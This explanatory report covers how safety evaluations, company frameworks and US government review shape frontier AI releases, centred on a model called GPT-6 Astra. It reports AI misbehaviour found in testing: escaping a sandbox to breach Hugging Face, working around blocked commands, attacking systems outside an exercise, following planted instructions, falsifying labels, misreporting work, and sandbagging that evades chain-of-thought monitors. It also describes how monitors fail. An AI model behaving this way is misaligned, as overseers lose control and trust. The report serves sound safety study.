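# How safety tests and regulation decide which frontier AI models are released, to whom and where

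## What it means to release a frontier model, and what can stop it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The definition sets no fixed bar, so the models it covers change as the field advances. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it a "moving relative benchmark". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading frontier models. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also work on them.

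Developers test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and disobedience before selling them, and in 2026 the US government drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing some of them before release. OpenAI has cancelled one planned release because of test results, and the government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. People disagree about how far tests and rules now decide which models reach users.

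An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. Some measure ability, for instance whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Others measure alignment, meaning whether the model stays within its instructions and authority and acts as its developer intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and protections, describes an alignment test in which a model doing office work meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and testers watch what it does next. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

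A safeguard is a protection against misuse or against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitor what the model does with its tools. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do at each level of risk; OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, an evaluation's findings determine what the developer must do next, which is usually to add safeguards.

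### Four ways to put a model to use

A developer can deploy a model internally, so that only its own staff and systems use it. In a restricted release, only people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved can use the model. Under general availability, any customer or member of the public in the countries served can use it. In all three cases the developer keeps control of the model, so it can later add a filter, close an account or shut the model down.

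A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Publishing them differs from other kinds of release because anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer therefore has to finish any tests it means to rely on before publishing the weights.

A model can cause harm even when it is used only inside the company that built it. In July 2026, it was disclosed that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's framework now requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra even when only OpenAI's own staff are using it.

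### One model from training to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went past every point at which somebody could have stepped in.

The earliest stage to be paused was training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, although Astra was not involved. It used the time to harden the isolation of its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. OpenAI held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

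OpenAI next introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations for use inside the company. A new Astra model had to pass these tests, then go through an initial period of restricted deployment, before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. Monitoring covered all of the model's tool use and could page a human, who could stop the job. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules until it did.

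On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a level at which its framework requires stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI describes this as a delay, but its length is unknown because the model had no public release date.

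Before launch, private firms attacked Astra's safeguards, and specialist organisations measured its biological and cyber abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. It judged that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's reasoning so often included remarks that it was probably being tested. OpenAI published all of this in the system card and released the model. Outside testers at this stage can report awkward findings to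 the developer, and perhaps to the public, but OpenAI does not describe any of them as having the power to hold a model back.

The US government also reviewed Astra. Under an unpublished framework that followed a June 2026 executive order, officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the review to Axios and stressed that the process was voluntary, but said that OpenAI "of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

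OpenAI made the release decision itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

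OpenAI can still intervene after the model's launch. A monitor can pause or end a conversation in which the model seems to be exceeding its instructions, and the company can move a suspicious account to stricter settings or ban it. A government can also intervene after launch, as one did with Anthropic in June.

### Release conditions and the five outcomes

A release condition is a requirement that, if unmet, changes whether, when, to whom, where or in what form a developer releases a model. Many tests are not release conditions. Astra's system card, for example, reports scores on a benchmark of medical conversations but attaches no consequence to them. The blocking alignment evaluations are release conditions, at least for internal use, because a model that fails them does not go to the wider staff.

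When a release condition bites, one of five things happens to the model.

*Blocked* means the developer abandons a planned release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to the model just described. *Delayed* means the release comes later than it otherwise would have, as with GPT-6 Astra in August. *Restricted* means only approved users get the model. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned.

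*Altered* means that the product differs from what the developer could have shipped. On a set of tasks that require a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw can be attacked), the standard version of GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4%, while the version for vetted security teams completed 92%. Both versions use the same model behind different safeguards, so a company that buys the standard version does not get everything the benchmarks measured.

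A model is *withdrawn* when its users lose access to it, permanently or temporarily. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.

Several of these outcomes can apply to one model, and three applied to Astra. The labels also don't show who was responsible for an outcome or why. A government can restrict a model that has passed its developer's tests, and a developer can block one that no government has objected to, so the cause has to be established case by case.

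### Three strengths of one claim

People who say that safety evaluation and regulation now determine which AI products come out may mean any of three things.

The claim that safety tests decide releases may mean only that tests inform them. Developers run evaluations, use the results to shape safeguards, and read them before deciding whether to release a model. This is true, but it is compatible with a bad result changing nothing. For example, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was a substantially worse guide to misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It called the decline serious but released Astra anyway, on the ground that the model respected security restrictions better than its predecessor. That may well have been a reasonable decision. But OpenAI could weigh the result against others and set it aside, so the result was evidence rather than a condition of release.

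A bolder claim is that tests can stop releases. Supporting it takes an example of a product that a company wanted to ship but didn't because of test results. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like such a case. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays reporting that the model was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something of value. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it had scored poorly on alignment tests because it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its task. This is better evidence than the August delay, because nobody can say what the schedule would have been in that case, but it still rests on the company's own account of its reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with the decision but objects that a private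 company should not be making it. The objection has force only because, as far as anyone could see, no law or official had required OpenAI to cancel the model.

The strongest claim is that a company needs permission from the law or the government to release a model. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, argues that the United States already has de facto licensing, in which companies need approval even though no law requires it. It cites the export controls on Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and a report on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. But the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center concedes that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but thinks that no company could have missed what had just happened to Anthropic.

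It is unclear whether the administration approved the first partners in that launch, which would be something close to a licence, or was only told about them. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI said only in its announcement that it had shared their participation with the government.

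Proving the boldest of the three versions would not prove the other two, as the GPT-5.6 case shows. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that release, had not crossed OpenAI's critical cyber threshold. In tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. The government still asked for a restricted launch, so official approval can matter a great deal even when the developer's own test does not stop a release.

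### Release decisions before 2025

Developers were holding language models back on safety grounds before any of these rules existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and it called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong. It then released larger versions in steps, which it called staged release, while research partners studied the model. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already out, could still change its plan to publish the full model. By then it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which limited what holding it back could achieve.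 OpenAI released the full weights nine months after the first announcement. It reported no strong evidence of misuse and said it was more inclined to publish because readers rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. This test informed the release, but nothing bound OpenAI to act on the result, since it had set no score in advance that would have kept the model private.

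The first promises to a government came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, and to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and the White House called the arrangement a "bridge to government action". Under the heading on safe products, the companies committed only to testing. The text set no pass mark or penalty and did not say what should follow a bad result, so a company could release a model despite alarming test results without breaking its promise to test.

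Company safety frameworks go well beyond the White House text because they set out what the company must do when a test goes badly. However, companies write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections. OpenAI's framework still required a slowdown in August 2026, when the company applied it to Astra.

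## How tests of dangerous capabilities trigger release conditions

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it was applying a rule that the leading developers' safety frameworks share. Each developer defines capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability in particular areas of risk. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have the corresponding safeguards in place before using or releasing it. A worrying test result can therefore delay a model's use or release, but does not block it permanently.

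OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying such a model. A model at the Critical level would create an unprecedented risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

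Test scores do not trigger safeguards automatically. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated tests, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that deeper work is needed, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. The group also considers how much it trusts each test. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 framework does not discuss the tests in detail, so nobody can work out from it what score would hold a model back.

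Anthropic's original policy was the most direct version of the rule. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company attached protections to each level of capability and promised to pause if they were not ready before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since abandoned that promise. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard alone.

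OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. At both companies, S therefore depends partly on what other developers do.

### The thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

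| Area of risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** meaningful help for novices in making known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without a person | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, weapons of catastrophic potential. A further threshold covers new weapons that would otherwise need rare expertise |
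| Cyber attacks | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. **Critical:** exploits unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a goal alone | No threshold in the policy's table |
| AI research | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

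Both companies set similar biological thresholds. The first is whether a model helps people with little training, and the second is whether it helps capable people make something new. For new weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

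Both texts also use a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares its well-funded team with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The fixed date matters because, if each model were compared only with the previous one, a long series of small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any one model crossing the threshold.

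The two companies differ sharply on cyber attacks, since Anthropic's table has no threshold for them. Axios reported that Anthropic still released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, in June, and that its head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that launch. But outsiders have no published threshold against which to check that caution.

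Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the rate of progress, is much lower than OpenAI's Critical level, which requires roughly five times the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would multiply effective scale by 9 × 9 = 81, and fitting in five would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

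Anthropic has declared this threshold met. An amendment to its prospectus, filed on 10 November, bases the finding on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because an expected change in the pace of research can meet Anthropic's threshold even if no existing model has caused it.

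The consequences also apply more to the company than to any one model. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, fund ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. None of these measures blocks a release. Later that month, Anthropic took the further step of pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

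Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse together when assessing the model against these levels, and treats cybersecurity separately. OpenAI has no nuclear or radiological threshold. In 2025 it made these risks a research topic instead, partly because the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get.

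These texts can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, judged Astra by definitions it had written in April 2025.

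### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's definitions, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working exploits, without human help, for zero-day flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day flaws are those the software's makers do not yet know about, and hardened systems have added defences that make their flaws difficult to exploit. The second is to devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

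OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the Critical level. The announcement followed a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the code that fixed it, and makes five attempts to build an exploit. A grader checks which of 16 milestones the model reached across those attempts. The score for the flaw is the share of milestones reached, or 100% if any attempt ended in running code of the attacker's choice. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning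 effort tested.

A score of 100% on ExploitBench means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on every flaw. The flaws were already public, and the target was only one component of a browser. The Critical level concerns unknown flaws in complete, defended systems, so even a perfect score could not show that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI also worried that the score was inflated by contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes answers to the test. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one, publicly documented in 2024, and exploited that. This skill might be useful to an attacker, but the task was meant to measure a different one.

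So OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units used to measure a model's output. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits. The results resolved the concern about memory and, by accident, provided some direct evidence on zero-day flaws.

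Other tests also put Astra well ahead of Sol. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran two of those below.

| Test | What the model faced | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, nearly all involving unknown flaws | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse without their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% solved | 68.7% solved |
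| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 long attack exercises | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |

The expert assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, its central part, along with standard research tools and up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research, as human researchers normally do by telling such a system where to look and when to give up. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both products and turned them into working exploits. The work took 29 hours for the browser, plus another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release, and less than 12 hours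 for the kernel. Sol had never produced a complete exploit in its own browser tests.

These findings led to the 1 September designation. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

The evidence does not fit the definition of Critical perfectly. OpenAI's summary uses the definition that requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments it published describe success against only two. Irregular saw Astra succeed against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. A sceptic could reasonably put Astra just short of Critical. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows, and if it was wrong, the mistake led to more protection.

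### Why "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof

Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a system during a test, that proves it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a company has to treat a model as possibly above the threshold until it can show that the model is below it, so gaps in the testing count against release. If safeguards were required only once tests had proved a model dangerous, those gaps would favour release, and a developer in a hurry would have little reason to look harder.

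OpenAI's framework supports this reading. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Under the framework, work on safeguards should also start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI therefore tightened its controls on Astra 25 days before the company was ready to say the model was Critical.

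The framework is even stricter about a model that has reached Critical, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI followed that part. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain such a standard, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the update as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), while some of Astra's training and testing continued under new controls.

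A company that can't rule out a capability level should arguably follow the rules for that level. OpenAI can answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and had by then written strict controls for the model, but controls written for one model under pressure are weaker than a standard set beforehand. Companies set conditions in advance so that they don't have to invent them when a valuable model is ready for release.

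Another weakness is that the developer decides whether it has met its own burden of proof. In its recommendations for the industry and governments, Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

### What happens when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. This is a serious problem for release decisions because a developer can use a test of dangerous ability to clear a model only if the model fails it. While models did badly on OpenAI's older cyber tests, the company could cite the results as evidence that they were below the High threshold. Once models passed, it could no longer use the tests as evidence that those models, or stronger ones, were below it.

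OpenAI has retired both of the automated cyber tests it used for the High level because they were saturated, and it is considering retiring two of its four tests for High biological ability. The replacements may not last long either. SRE-Bench, which first appeared in OpenAI's system cards with Astra, uses privately developed programs so that no model could have seen the answers. This prevents contamination but doesn't make the test harder, and Astra solved 99.2% of it.

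One remedy is to use harder questions whose answers have not been published. For the Critical level of biological capability, OpenAI added three tests based on unpublished laboratory data. In one, models predict which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. A version of Astra trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against an indicative threshold of 0.75. Astra did not cross the threshold in any of the four current tests for this level, so they can still help to rule the level out. How reassuring this is depends on where the thresholds are set, and OpenAI concedes that setting them is difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

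Expert assessments against real products have no maximum score, so a model cannot saturate them in the same way. But they are slow. They also cover few targets and are hard to repeat under the same conditions, which makes it difficult to tell how much more dangerous the next model is.

When neither remedy is enough, the developer can assume that the model has reached the level instead of trying to rule it out. The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's cyber tests have reached roughly this point, because its framework has no level above Critical. If a successor to Astra is twice as good at breaking into systems, its score won't trigger a higher category of safeguards, and OpenAI will have to decide whether the existing ones are still strong enough.

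### How a test can understate ability

Testers call getting a model to show what it can do elicitation. A badly worded prompt, a missing tool or a short time limit can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to elicit it.

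The way refusals are scored can move a model across a threshold. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, which raised Astra's score to 90%.

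SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, instead corrects for refusals by excluding those questions. On OpenAI's 60 questions, this would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Either correction puts Astra over the threshold. OpenAI's method is more cautious because it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to deal with. To test whether it could catch Astra doing this, OpenAI told the model to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught the deception on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deception. On a set of programming tasks,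 it caught none of the deception by Astra.

Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they do not show that it sandbags without being told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still lists the finding among the most important facts about the launch, and the system card concludes that OpenAI probably could not reliably detect the model secretly trying to underperform.

Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it could cast doubt on OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI research, which both rest partly on scores that were not high enough. In AI research, for instance, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, and OpenAI judged that to be under the indicative threshold. Sandbagging casts no doubt on the finding that Astra is Critical for cyber attacks.

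To deal with sandbagging, the framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. That estimate is easy to calculate for refusals, which are visible, but much harder for wrong answers, since a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. Among other developers, Google discusses deliberate underperformance in its biological and nuclear assessment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation of its report that they might have more than it believes.

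### How a test can overstate harm

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, often because the target lacks defences that a real one would have. After Astra first broke into the browser, OpenAI's experts discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the finished product. They asked Astra to try again on the official release. If it had failed, the first result would have been weak evidence about real browsers, and the case for calling the model Critical would have been much weaker.

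Shortcuts in a test can inflate scores too. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred that exactly one worked, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 software flaws, guards against a similar problem by using a second AI system to check that the model exploited the intended flaw. This check would exclude the kind of substitution that Astra made on ExploitBench.

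Developers also deliberately overstate the risk somewhat. They switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the results show what someone could do after bypassing those safeguards or stealing the model. The ordinary product can do much less. OpenAI notes that Astra's results on the 20 recent flaws reflect the access it gives to vetted security teams, not the standard version.

Test results probably differ most from real-world ability in biology, where answering questions about an experiment is very different from carrying one out. In a SecureBio test of evading biosecurity screening, Astra gave the first response to earn full credit on both criteria, but SecureBio's expert reviewers questioned whether the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice. Laboratory studies can measure the difference more directly by checking whether people do better at real experiments with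 the model's help. OpenAI says such studies may still change its conclusion that Astra is High in biology, and it is keeping the High safeguards in place in the meantime.

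## How tests of alignment decide a release

GPT-6 Astra can break into well-defended software, and OpenAI had to judge whether it would do so without being asked. For a model with Critical cyber ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against both attackers who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Filters that look for malicious users don't help when the user is innocent, so OpenAI needs evidence of how the model tends to behave.

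Alignment evaluations measure what a model does when it has a choice, whereas capability tests measure what it can do at its best. The result of an alignment evaluation is a rate that applies only to the test setting, so a model that misbehaves in half of the tests may misbehave very rarely in ordinary work. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, Anthropic said that it was studying "model propensities for harmful action", VentureBeat reported. It was not trying to estimate how often opportunities for such action arise in real life, or whether the action would succeed.

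A tester needs many runs to show that a model's failure rate is low. If a model fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. So after 300 runs without a failure, a tester can rule out a failure rate above 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, but can't rule out one of 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks would fail about 5,000 times.

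### Temptations, barriers and audits

Most alignment evaluations put the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated reviewer has just refused to let the model run a command. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it tries nearly the same command again or works around the reviewer.

In a honeypot test, a model can take a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI made one from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Testers put a second flag in a nearby system that was easier to attack but not part of the task. A well-aligned model should leave that system alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face breach, which began with difficult problems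 from the same benchmark.

Other tests measure honesty. OpenAI gives the model a question that calls for a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final answer mentions that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. Sol also misreported its work four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to invite false reports.

Developers can also audit behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor then graded the results for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned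 plan, and the monitor flagged neither model at that level.

Auditors can also work from real incidents. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was.

The results for Astra and its predecessor come from OpenAI's system card. Apollo Research ran the data-labelling test.

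| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Retrying the command or working around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Honeypot | A substantial attack on the system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Any misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
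| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | A flag at level 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Data labelling (Apollo) | Falsifying labels in a simulated research project | 36% | 0.17% |

### What the honeypot result covers

OpenAI gave the honeypot result the most prominence. It announced on 1 September that Sol had gone after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Sol's figure in the system card is 55.4%.

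Both figures come from deliberately harsh conditions. OpenAI chose the hardest problems, ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, and set its cyber safeguards to monitor without intervening. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately, so it had many chances to turn to the shortcut after failing. The figures do not describe normal use, where the safeguards are active and few users set impossible hacking problems. OpenAI also warns that the test covers just two planted systems and offers limited evidence about other tasks.

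OpenAI says it built no honeypot exercises to train Astra to pass this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training. It created the refused-command test only after Astra had finished training.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, was still not reassured. He said that when specific behaviours fall from a high rate to almost zero, it looks like "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses each known symptom and leaves the underlying drives in place. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted him in an article that called the launch irresponsible.

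The table gives him some support. Astra's failures disappear in the two tests closest to the Hugging Face incident, the honeypot and the message board, but only halve in the replayed coding tasks. The remaining coding flags included Astra weakening a safeguard to complete a deployment and giving an automated helper wider permissions than its job needed. Flags for searching for credentials became more common. But failures fell about two hundredfold in Apollo's test of falsifying research labels, which has little to do with hacking, so patches for known incidents would not obviously explain that drop. Astra seems to behave better than Sol across quite different tests, though how much better is uncertain.

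### Better behaved and harder to monitor

Astra's alignment scores improved, but its behaviour became harder to check. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. To test this monitoring, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, acting as the monitor, about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

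For most lengths of reasoning, Astra scored below Sol when the monitor could see only the chain of thought or could see everything. It scored higher when the monitor could see only its actions. The main reason for the lower scores is that Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

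Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this skill could in principle write reasoning to suit whoever is reading it. OpenAI has not found the cause of the increase, but is fairly confident that it did not come from grading the reasoning directly during training.

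The problem affects more than one model. Britain's AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its pre-release tests.

OpenAI released Astra because it gave the alignment results more weight. In August, OpenAI had presented monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. By the launch, it was calling alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers had told Astra to avoid detection, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all tool use by outside customers' Astra agents.

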